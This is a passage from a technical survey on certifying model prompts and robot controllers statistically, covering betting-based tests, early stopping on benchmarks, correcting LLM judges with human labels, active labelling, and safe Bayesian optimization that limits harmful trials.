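Both methods end with fixed-sequence testing, which stops at the first failure, even if that failure is due to chance. *Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Selection via Hypothesis Testing on Reliability Graphs* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2025) replaces the ordered list with a graph, in which an arrow from prompt A to prompt B means that A is expected to be more reliable.

Their 2026 monograph describes how to build the graph. The engineers find the Pareto frontier on the search data and compare the candidates in pairs, combining the p-values with any prior opinion about which is better. A statistical model for paired comparisons uses these results to score each candidate, and the scores divide the candidates into levels. A regression then links each candidate to those in the level above that best predict its reliability.

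On the certification data, the DAGGER algorithm tests the top level first and works downwards. When a candidate fails, the algorithm excludes only the candidates below it and continues testing along the other branches. The method controls the FDR even if the graph is wrong, although it may then certify fewer prompts.

Farzaneh and Simeone tested the method on prompts for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used Llama 3 70B to write 100 prompts for the smaller Llama 3 8B. They set the risk limit to 0.2 and the FDR level to 0.1, and used 1,000 examples for searching and another 1,000 for certification. GPT-4 Turbo provided the prior information by comparing pairs of prompts and picking the one more likely to produce a correct answer. Over 100 random splits, the graph method consistently certified shorter prompts than learn-then-test or Pareto Testing, and all three kept the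 FDR below 0.1.

The result doesn't show how often the deployed prompt broke the limit, because FDR control doesn't cover a deliberate choice of the shortest one.

### Splitting or testing adaptively

Splitting has an advantage when each configuration takes a lot of computation to create. In the guided-optimization experiments on fairness, each configuration specified the weight of a fairness term in training, so trying a new one meant training a new network. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues trained only ten, and used 3,618 examples for search and 4,522 for certification. Adaptive testing saves evaluations of networks that are already trained, and these take little computation compared with training.

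Splitting the data also works when there is no finite list of candidates, which adaptive learn-then-test needs before it starts. A threshold, for example, can take any value between 0 and 1. The engineers can search that range on one part of the data, and then they have to use the other part to certify only the few values they kept.

Adaptive testing is better when the candidates already exist and evaluations are hard to obtain, as with robot policies that need a real episode for every score. All of the episodes then count toward the certificate, including those that a separate search would have used up.

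A fixed final test can't stop early or continue after a near miss, but a final test that uses betting can do both. A single prompt with a risk of 0.1 then needs a wealth of only 10, which takes about 63 emails on average with the ideal bet. If one answer key scores every prompt, this brings the total to about 123 labels, including the 60 search emails, compared with 144 for adaptive testing throughout. But the search still takes 800 to 1,200 evaluations, so adaptive testing throughout needs far fewer judgements when each written reply must be judged separately.

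## Stopping early and using cheaper labels when configurations share test cases

When the engineers score all 20 prompts with one answer key, a prompt with a true risk of 0.1 needs about 144 labelled emails for its certificate, whichever prompts they test along the way. Choosing carefully which prompts to test therefore saves model runs but not labels. To save labels, the engineers have to stop sooner or get more evidence from each label. Most research on both approaches is about evaluating a single model on a benchmark, where the goal is usually a precise score rather than a certificate.

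### Stopping a benchmark early

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design that clinical trials use for checking results before a trial ends. The paper applies it to the results of 206 models on the Open VLM Leaderboard, which ranks models that take images as well as text. After every batch of 100 examples, the method computes a 95% confidence interval for the model's score, and the user stops when the interval is narrow enough. Stopping at plus or minus 2.5 points uses 80% less computation than running all 14,400 examples.

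Most of that saving comes from accepting a less precise answer. The full benchmark gives an interval of about plus or minus 1.35 points, compared with roughly 2.5 for early stopping. A user who had picked a fifth of the examples in advance would have got about the same 2.5. With the method, the user doesn't have to guess the right sample size for each model. Its guarantee is approximate and assumes independent examples, a score that is close to normally distributed and a number of looks fixed beforehand.

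*CELEUS* (2026) builds its 95% interval from e-processes, so the user can check it after every example and stop at any point. A small language model first guesses the loss on each example in a fixed test pool. The method then draws examples at random, favouring those where the guess is likely to be wrong, and uses the true results to correct the guesses. On a sentiment-classification task with 68,221 examples, it needed 3,156 labels to reach an interval 5 points wide, 54% fewer than the 6,889 needed by an ordinary betting interval on randomly chosen examples. On two other tasks, it saved 60% and 62%.

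A version with no small model and no preference among the examples reduced the labels needed for the sentiment task to 3,844. The small model's guesses and the guided choice of examples account for 18% to 38% of the total saving, depending on the task. They require running the model under test on the whole pool in advance, so they save labels but not model runs.

The interval in *CELEUS* covers the model's risk on future cases as well as on the pool, and half of the allowed error probability is reserved for the difference between the two. With a pool of 1,000 examples, this alone makes the interval more than 9 points wide. A pool smaller than about 3,500 can't reach the 5-point target even if every example is labeled. But the coverage is dependable. In a simulated setting with a nominal error rate of 5%, the *CELEUS* interval missed the true value 2% of the time, compared with 16% for Cer-Eval,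 an earlier method that regroups the examples as results come in.

The third method comes from the UK AI Security Institute. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) fits a Bayesian model to the results so far and stops testing when the 97% credible interval, the range with a 97% probability of containing the true score under the model, is less than 5 points wide. A second rule stops testing when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. Pilditch tried the method in nine settings that combined three types of score with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 test items, each run ten times. All the planned trials ran, and the software recorded where the method would have stopped.

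Stopping early would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. The truncated scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most. The savings were smallest for right-or-wrong scores and largest for continuous ones. One right-or-wrong setting had a success rate of about 50%. By a simple binomial calculation, it would need about 1,900 trials for a 97% interval narrow enough to meet the first stopping rule. Every right-or-wrong setting stopped by about 820 trials, so the second rule probably ended that run.

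This method controls the width of the interval but not how often the interval contains the true value. In Pilditch's own simulation, intervals with a nominal level of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, because a single rare success can matter in tests for dangerous abilities.

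All three methods target an interval 5 points wide, but their percentage savings can't be compared because each is relative to a different baseline: a full benchmark for the first, another sequential method for the second, and ten repetitions of every item for the third.

### A precise score or a certificate

Engineers who want to certify a prompt can often stop before the confidence interval for its risk narrows to 5 percentage points. Suppose a prompt has a true risk of 0.1 and the limit is 0.2. Measuring the risk to within 2.5 points with 95% confidence takes about 550 labels, but certifying that it is below 0.2 takes about 144.

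For a prompt with a risk of 0.19, stopping at a precision target ends the test too early. About 950 labels give the same precision, but the interval would run from roughly 0.165 to 0.215, which is too wide to settle whether the prompt can be certified. A betting test would need an average of 16,700 labels to certify it. Engineers can predict the number of labels from a precision target, but they need a certification target to know in advance what the test will establish.

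The two aims connect when an interval stays valid at every stopping time, because the engineers can then certify a prompt once the interval's upper end drops below the limit. This requires building the interval at the Bonferroni level for 20 prompts. The intervals in *CELEUS* would qualify with that adjustment, but Pilditch's would not. Arviv and colleagues also tried a rule that drops a model once its score is clearly below 60 points. It removed 86 of the 206 models early and reduced total testing from 50% of the full benchmark to 30%, with a target precision of ±2 points for the remaining models.

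### Correcting an automated judge

An automated judge is a model that supplies labels in place of a person. For the emails, it could be a larger language model that labels each one with an order number and complaint type. The engineers can then score every prompt against the judge's labels on thousands of emails.

A certificate based only on the judge's scores would apply to agreement with the judge, not to correctness. Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) demonstrated this in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, using compressed versions of a Llama model that were allowed to lose at most 10% of the original's performance. Versions picked on the judge's scores alone could lose more than that, and the loss grew as the judge got worse.

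The remedy comes from prediction-powered inference, a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few true labels. The engineers pair each labelled email with a fresh group of $r$ unlabelled ones. Let $Y_i$ be the human answer for email $X_i$, let $f(X_i)$ be the judge's answer, and let $\tilde X_1, \dots, \tilde X_r$ be the unlabelled emails. The corrected loss is

$$\ell_i = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} L\big(\tilde X_j, f(\tilde X_j)\big) + L(X_i, Y_i) - L\big(X_i, f(X_i)\big).$$

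The first term is the prompt's average loss according to the judge. The other two measure the judge's error on the one email that a human labelled. Suppose the judge marks the prompt wrong on 15% of the unlabelled emails. If the judge and the human give the same label on the labelled email, the corrected loss is 0.15. If the judge marks a correct answer wrong, it is $0.15 + 0 - 1 = -0.85$, and if the judge passes a wrong answer, it is 1.15.

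The first and last terms cancel on average because both have the judge's average loss as their expected value. This leaves the middle term, whose expected value is the prompt's true risk. The correction is therefore unbiased however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled and unlabelled emails come from the same source. The engineers can use $\ell_i$ in the betting formula in place of the ordinary loss.

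But the betting formula also needs a cap on the loss. The corrected loss can range from $-1$ to 2, so the largest safe bet falls from $1/(1-\alpha)$ to $1/(2-\alpha)$. With a limit of $\alpha = 0.2$, it falls from 1.25 to 0.56, which is less than the ideal bet of 0.625 for a prompt with a risk of 0.1 tested without a judge.

The smaller bet can lose much of the benefit of using the judge. With a perfect judge and unlimited unlabelled emails, the corrected loss would always be exactly 0.1. At that loss, a prompt reaches a wealth of 200 in 45 emails with the old maximum bet, but needs 98 with a bet of 0.56.

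A poor judge also adds noise. Each time it disagrees with the human, the corrected loss jumps up or down by 1, so a bettor has to bet less to avoid going broke. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) cites a result by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that the correction can at best halve the number of labels if the judge is no better at the task than the model under test.

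### How far to rely on the judge

The engineers can reduce both problems by giving the judge less weight. They multiply the two terms that contain the judge's answers by a reliance factor $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The corrected loss is still unbiased, because those terms cancel on average, but its range narrows to $[-\rho, 1+\rho]$. Setting $\rho$ to 1 gives the full correction, and lowering it to 0 removes the judge's answers entirely.

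The table shows approximately how many labels are needed to reach a wealth of 200 for a prompt with a risk of 0.1. It assumes ideal bets, plenty of unlabelled emails, and a judge whose mistakes are half false alarms and half missed errors.

| Judge wrong about | No judge ($\rho = 0$) | Half reliance ($\rho = 0.5$) | Full reliance ($\rho = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% of answers | 144 | 79 | 98 |
| 2% of answers | 144 | 85 | 104 |
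| 10% of answers | 144 | 119 | 140 |
| 20% of answers | 144 | 171 | 225 |

In the last row, the judge misses every error that the prompt makes, so using it increases the number of labels needed. Half reliance works better than full reliance even when the judge is perfect, because it allows a larger bet.

Because the best factor isn't known in advance, R-AutoEval+, the method of Park and colleagues, tries several at once. The engineers choose, say, ten values from 0 to 1, split their starting wealth equally among them and play a separate betting game with each. They certify the prompt when the total wealth reaches the threshold. The games with useful factors soon hold nearly all the wealth, so the total behaves increasingly like the wealth in the best game.

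One of the ten games does not use the judge, so the total is always at least a tenth of what that game would have earned with the whole stake. In the email example, making up a factor of ten takes about 63 more labels, which is the most that a useless judge can add on average. The number is usually smaller because games with neighbouring factors earn similar amounts.

Park and colleagues prove that R-AutoEval+ needs no more labels than the better of plain betting and full reliance on the judge, and fewer if the judge is accurate enough. The proof applies in the limit as the error level approaches zero, where a fixed overhead like the 63 labels no longer matters. That overhead can matter at 0.005, the error level each of 20 prompts gets under Bonferroni.

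In one simulation, the true risk was 0.1 and the limit was 0.12. Because this margin is small, the bets are small and the wider range hardly matters. The betting money moved to factors around 0.9 when the judge was right 99% of the time, around 0.5 when it was right 90% of the time, and to 0 when it was right 70% of the time.

They then tested the method on the compressed Llama models, using 100 to 300 human-labelled questions and three unlabelled questions for each labelled one. With an accurate judge, R-AutoEval+ certified smaller models than either alternative. With a heavily compressed judge, it did about as well as plain betting. In a second test, with 25 prompts, 200 labels and a Bonferroni correction, it found shorter prompts than both alternatives at every level of judge quality. They set the risk limit at the lowest value at which relying fully on the strongest judge certified at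 least one prompt, which suits methods that use a judge. They report the size of the chosen model or prompt at a given number of labels, but not how many labels the method saves.

Farzaneh and Simeone report results for 20 settings of their wireless scheduler. The loss was 1 if the average delay in an episode exceeded 10 milliseconds, and the limit on average loss was 0.3. With 80 labelled episodes per setting, full reliance on the judge certified 94% of the reliable settings, compared with 59% for plain betting, which was still below 80% after 2,000 episodes. R-AutoEval+ caught up with full reliance in fewer than 50 rounds.

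The judge in that test was a formula that used the true loss. After the correction, each observation equaled one tenth of the true loss plus nine tenths of the true risk, the quantity being tested. The observations also stayed between 0 and 1, so the largest safe bet didn't shrink. The result is close to the best any judge could achieve, and a real language model would help less.

### Choosing which cases to label

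A judge can also help decide where a human label would add most. *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) shows how to do this while keeping the certificate valid. As each case arrives, the tester chooses a probability $q$ of having it labelled, using only what is known before the label. The tester divides the loss by $q$ if the case is labelled and counts it as 0 otherwise. For example, a loss of 1 on a case with $q = 0.25$ becomes 4 a quarter of the time and 0 the rest of the time, so its average is still 1.

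The tester can also predict the loss on every case and apply the weighting only to the difference between the true loss and the prediction. Bad predictions slow the test but can't invalidate it.

This flexibility again requires smaller bets, because a loss can now be as large as 1 divided by the smallest labelling probability. If that probability is 0.1, the largest safe bet at a limit of 0.2 falls from 1.25 to about 0.10.

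Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro calibrated an image classifier that returns a set of possible labels for each picture. A threshold controls the size of the sets, and they wanted the smallest sets that contain the true label at least 90% of the time. One label per picture is enough to score every threshold. They labelled 30% of the pictures, favouring those where the classifier was unsure, in proportion to the standard deviation of the predicted loss. After 3,000 labels, this produced smaller sets than labelling every picture or a random 30%, and the rate of unsafe thresholds stayed below the permitted 5%.

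Later methods apply the same rule to language-model judges. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combine the scores of several judges and ask for human labels where those labels are hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, they needed about 870 labels for an interval 10 points wide, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100.

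For a threshold test, labelling cases with probability proportional to the judge's uncertainty can work poorly. Zhou and colleagues explain that this rule rarely selects cases where the judge is confident, so an unexpected label on one of them gets a very large weight. The tester has to keep every bet small enough to survive such a label, even if none ever occurs.

For example, suppose the judge correctly predicts a 50% chance of error on the hard emails, which are a fifth of the total, and a 1% chance on the easy ones. The prompt's risk is then 0.108. The engineers can label 30% of the emails. Under the uncertainty rule, they label each hard email with probability 0.84 and each easy one with probability 0.17. An error on an easy email then counts as a loss of about 6, and the largest safe bet is 0.17.

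| How the engineers choose | Hard emails labelled | Easy emails labelled | Labels to reach a wealth of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge, every email | 100% | 100% | 173 |
| In proportion to uncertainty | 84% | 17% | 144 |
| At random | 30% | 30% | 123 |
| Hard emails twice as often | 50% | 25% | 110 |

(All but the first row use the judge's predictions to correct the loss, and assume the best constant bet.)

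Random labelling beats the uncertainty rule here, and a mild preference for hard emails beats both. The method of Zhou and colleagues computes the best compromise between the two rules as labels come in. It labels each case with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall short of the bettor's expectations. They use it to decide whether an update has made a model better, worse or neither. In their simulations, labelling in proportion to uncertainty needed more labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%, and their method's lead grew.

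### Combining the savings across prompts

Judge-corrected wealth is still an e-process for each prompt, so the engineers can use it with Bonferroni or e-BH and choose the next prompt by any policy. Farzaneh and Simeone describe this combination, but their wireless test gave every setting the same number of labels, so it measured only the judge's contribution.

If all 20 prompts use the same labels, the engineers also have to decide which prompt's difficult emails to label more often, since an email that is easy for one prompt may be hard for another. They could favor emails that are difficult for the leading prompt, much as Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro tuned their choice of pictures to the best threshold found so far. The other prompts' tests may then take longer to reach a decision, but they stay valid because the engineers know the labelling probabilities and use them to weight every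 prompt's loss.

Drawing emails at random from a fixed pool also helps preserve the e-BH guarantee when prompt B is tested on stored emails that prompt A has already answered. The proof in *CELEUS* treats all the answers in the pool as fixed, so the only randomness is in the draw. B's next loss, properly weighted, therefore equals B's risk on the pool on average, whatever the engineers know about A's results. The certificate covers only the pool, and the engineers need a further allowance to extend it to future mail.

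Using a judge reduces the number of labels needed but requires more model runs. If the engineers use nine unlabelled emails for each labelled one, they run the model ten times per label. At half reliance, with a judge that is wrong about 2% of answers, a prompt with a risk of 0.1 needs about 86 labels and 860 runs, compared with 144 of each without the judge. In this case, the judge saves money only if a label costs more than about 12 runs.

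Choosing prompts adaptively matters more in that case because it saves runs. With one good prompt and 19 bad ones at a risk of 0.3, testing all 20 side by side until the good one passes would take about 17,000 runs. If the engineers test one prompt at a time and drop each when its wealth falls to 0.1, they need about 2,800 runs and the same 86 labels.

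## When testing a bad configuration does harm

If a prompt makes a model misread a stored email, the test wastes one model run, but a robot arm that fails a test may drop a parcel, damage a shelf or injure someone. Zecchin and colleagues recommend adaptive testing where a test "presents safety risks", but they ran their robot experiment in a simulator and counted testing rounds, not how often the bad policies ran.

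Suppose the engineers have five controllers for a robot arm. A trial has a loss of 1 if the arm fails and 0 otherwise. The risk limit is again 0.2 and the error level 0.1, so with five candidates a certificate needs a wealth of 50. One controller has a true risk of 0.1 and the other four have a risk of 0.4. The engineers bet 0.625 each time and stop at the first certificate. The expected counts are roughly these:

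| Schedule | Trials | Trials of unreliable controllers | Failures, all controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five side by side | 535 | 430 | 180 |
| Epsilon-greedy, $\varepsilon = 0.25$ | 150 | 45 | 29 |
| One at a time, dropping a controller when its wealth falls to 0.1 | 135 | 27 | 22 |

The good controller needs about 107 trials under every schedule and fails in about 11 of them, so no schedule can avoid those failures.

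Counting failures can still misstate the harm. Suppose one controller fails 40% of the time by dropping a box, which costs 20 euros, and another fails 15% of the time by hitting a rack, which costs 5,000 euros. Only the second is reliable under the limit, but it costs an average of 750 euros per trial, compared with 8 euros for the first. The engineers can consider these costs when choosing the next test because the certificate is valid under any acquisition policy.

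Robotics research also usually judges these tests by how many trials they save. The sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) compares two robot policies with up to 32% fewer trials than earlier sequential methods, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends such tests to graded scores. If the two policies run equally often, half of the trials go to the worse one, however early the test stops.

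### Why choosing by evidence doesn't limit harm

Epsilon-greedy choice cuts the number of trials run on unreliable controllers from 430 to about 45. About 15 of these come from the greedy part, mostly early on. All five controllers start with a wealth of 1, so the first choice is arbitrary, and an unreliable controller can lead for a while after a few lucky trials. The random part adds about 30, because a quarter of the trials go to a controller drawn at random and four of the five are unreliable.

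The random draws also fall on bad controllers more and more often as the test succeeds, because certified controllers leave the pool.

Suppose the engineers ask for two certificates, with a limit of 1,000 trials. Only one controller is reliable, so the run will almost certainly continue to the limit. The good controller gets about 107 trials and the bad ones get the other 893, the same as under uniform choice. Evidence-driven choice reduces harm only if the run stops soon after the good candidates are certified.

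### Dropping a controller needs no proof

The engineers can avoid most of those 893 trials by removing a controller from the pool once it looks hopeless. If they drop any controller whose wealth falls to 0.1, each bad one gets about 13 trials. All four bad controllers are gone after about 50 trials, and the run ends.

Testers can drop a controller without proving that it is unreliable, because dropping a good one by mistake loses an option but leaves every certificate valid. They can use any rule, such as dropping a controller after three failures in its first ten trials, or because an operator dislikes how the arm moves.

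Proving that a controller is bad takes more trials and causes more failures than dropping it. To prove it, the engineers would bet against the hypothesis that the risk is at most 0.2. If the controller's risk is 0.4, the ideal bet doubles the wealth after each failure and cuts it by a quarter after each success. Reaching a wealth of 10 then takes at least 22 trials on average, with about 9 failures, and reaching 200 takes at least 51, with about 20 failures. Dropping the controller when the wealth in the original bet falls to 0.1 results in about 5 failures.

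Both games can use the same trials, so running both requires no extra ones. Running more trials just for the proof makes sense only if someone else needs it, such as the operators of another site that runs the same controller.

The engineers can also cap the damage by stopping after a fixed number of failures, because the guarantee holds at any stopping time. A cap of ten would usually be too low here, since the good controller alone fails about 11 times on average before the test certifies it.

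An operator can reduce the harm of a trial by halting the arm before it hits something, but the engineers must then score the trial as a failure. If they discard it for lack of a result, a controller that crashes often can look reliable.

### Searching without unsafe settings

None of these measures protects the arm in the first trial of a bad controller. Some methods from control engineering do, if the configurations are numerical and similar settings behave alike. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) groups methods by how many violations of the limits they allow during the search. Constrained Bayesian optimization allows any number and requires only the final setting to meet the limits. Other methods allow a fixed number, and safe Bayesian optimization allows none.

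The best-known safe method is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. It needs at least one setting that the engineers already know to be safe, and a limit $L$ on how fast performance can change between neighbouring settings. A Gaussian process supplies a lower confidence bound $\ell(x)$ on the average score of each setting $x$. A new setting $x'$ at distance $d(x,x')$ counts as safe if

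$$\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h,$$

where $h$ is the lowest acceptable average score.

Suppose the engineers are tuning the gain of a controller, which sets how strongly the arm reacts to errors. The average score must be at least 0.8, and it changes by at most 0.2 per unit of gain. If trials at a gain of 5 show an average score of at least 0.9, every gain from 4.5 to 5.5 is safe. If trials at 5.5 then show at least 0.95, the safe range extends to 6.25. Among the safe settings that might be the best or might extend the range, SafeOpt tests the one whose average score is most uncertain.

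If the assumptions hold, with probability at least $1-\delta$ every setting tried has an average score of at least $h$, and the search gets close to the best setting it can reach. It cannot reach a better gain of 9 if the gains in between are unsafe. The guarantee applies to average scores, so in pass-or-fail trials a "safe" setting may still fail one time in five.

In one experiment, Sui and colleagues replayed the film ratings of a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top score. SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the rating threshold, but the fourth film recommended by an ordinary search scored below it.

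### When the smoothness assumption fails

SafeOpt's confidence bounds depend on a limit on the function's norm, which measures how irregular the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot yet reliably derive this limit from what they know about a machine. They say that, to their knowledge, all earlier implementations replaced the proven width of the confidence bounds with a rule of thumb, usually two standard deviations, which removes the safety guarantee. In their simulations, both guessing the limit and using the rule of thumb led to safety violations.

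Their alternative, LoSBO, identifies safe configurations using only the limit on the rate of change and a limit on the measurement noise. Engineers can sometimes get the rate limit from physics or a detailed simulation. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) extends the idea to several safety requirements at once.

*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) estimates the norm from the trials instead. The method generates many random functions that fit the results so far and uses their norms to set a cautious limit. The team ran it on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep upright. The proof assumes that the norm of the true function comes from the same distribution as the norms of the random ones, which the engineers can't check from the trials.

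### Allowing a fixed share of unsafe trials

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) introduces SAFE-BOCP, which allows some trials to use an unsafe setting but limits their fraction. In return, it needs no smoothness assumption. It still needs a setting known to be safe to start from.

The method keeps a running tally that rises after an unsafe trial and falls after a safe one. A higher tally widens the confidence bounds, which makes the search more cautious. When the tally reaches 1, the search may use only the settings that were known at the start to be safe.

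With a limit of 30% unsafe trials over 50 trials, the step size from the simulations, and a tally that starts at 0, each unsafe trial adds about 1.45 to the tally and each safe trial subtracts about 0.55. One unsafe trial at the start forces one trial of a known safe setting, which brings the tally down to 0.90. A second unsafe trial immediately after raises it to 2.35 and forces three more trials of a known safe setting. At most 15 of the 50 trials can be unsafe, even if the Gaussian process is completely wrong.

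In a simulation with a badly chosen model, SAFE-BOCP's violation rate stayed below 30% throughout the search. SafeOpt, which is designed to avoid all violations, had a rate above 30% for a large part of the search.

This version requires exact feedback on whether each setting is safe. With noisy feedback, Zhang and colleagues require a known bound on the probability of large errors, and count a trial as unsafe unless its result clears the safety limit by a margin. Pass-or-fail trials are too noisy for this. With 25 trials and an error level of 0.1, the chance that noise exceeds the margin in any one trial must be at most 0.4%, and a single success is not strong enough evidence to meet that requirement. The engineers would have to average many episodes into each trial, and an unsafe setting would do harm in all of them.

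### What a safe search doesn't certify

SAFE-BOCP limits how many unsafe configurations the search tries, but it doesn't identify the safe ones, and the configuration it recommends at the end may be unsafe. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues also distinguish limiting unsafe trials from certifying the chosen configuration. SafeOpt's guarantee covers the recommended configuration, but only if its smoothness assumption holds.

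The engineers can add a certificate by using the safe search as the acquisition policy in adaptive learn-then-test. They fix a grid of, say, 50 gains in advance, let the safe search pick the next gain to test, and keep a separate wealth for each one. If the smoothness assumption is wrong, a trial could still damage the arm, but the certificate remains valid. With 50 candidates instead of five, the wealth needed to certify a gain rises from 50 to 500. Trials at other gains help the search but don't count towards that gain's certificate.

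### Screening with a simulator

A simulated failure damages nothing, so the engineers can run every controller in simulation first and drop the ones that do badly. If the simulator is biased, they may drop a good controller or keep a bad one, but the certificate stays valid.

Suppose the simulator rejects 80% of unreliable controllers and 10% of good ones. With one good controller and four unreliable ones, tested one at a time with dropping, screening cuts the expected number of real trials of unreliable controllers from about 27 to about 5. But the engineers have a 10% chance of losing the only good controller. They can also set the threshold by the number of survivors, because the screen used none of the real trials. With two survivors, the threshold is 20 and the good controller needs about 82 trials instead of 107.

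Simulated results can also serve as evidence if real trials correct their bias, just as human labels correct an automated judge. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, did this for a robot arm that picks up toy food and other objects. They tested each policy on 60 real objects, then simulated those 60 and hundreds more. For one policy, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and the method needed over 25% fewer real trials to get an equally narrow confidence interval. For another, the correlation was 0.59 and the method needed over 20% fewer.

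They then tested the second policy only from starting positions where it usually did well. The correlation dropped to about zero, and the simulator saved nothing. So a simulator that has worked for one controller or set of tasks may not work for the next. Zecchin and colleagues list simulation-aided testing as a possible extension of their method.

### Screening with logged data

If a controller is already in use, its logs can help predict how a new one would do, which is called off-policy evaluation. One approach reweights the logged episodes by how much more likely the new controller was to take the same actions. This is unbiased, but the weights can become so large that a single episode decides the result. If the old controller chose an action half the time and the new one would choose it 90% of the time, each such step multiplies the weight by 1.8, and 20 steps multiply it by about 127,000.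 Another approach fits a model of the expected reward. Its predictions are steadier but can be badly biased.

The direction of prediction errors matters more for limiting harm than their average size. In *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kiyohara, Kishimoto and colleagues (2023) construct two prediction methods that score the same on three standard measures of accuracy. One underrates some good policies. The other overrates some bad ones, and it is the only one that puts them on the shortlist of three for live testing.

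One proposed score divides the improvement offered by the best shortlisted policy by the standard deviation of the shortlisted policies' true values. In its developers' benchmark of seven control tasks, the score disagreed with regret, a standard measure, about which prediction method was best in at least nine of ten runs on six of the tasks. The standard deviation is only a rough guide to harm, because it also rises when one shortlisted policy is much better than the others. Engineers worried about damage would do better to compare how many unreliable policies each method shortlists, but they can do this only on past problems where they know the policies' true values.
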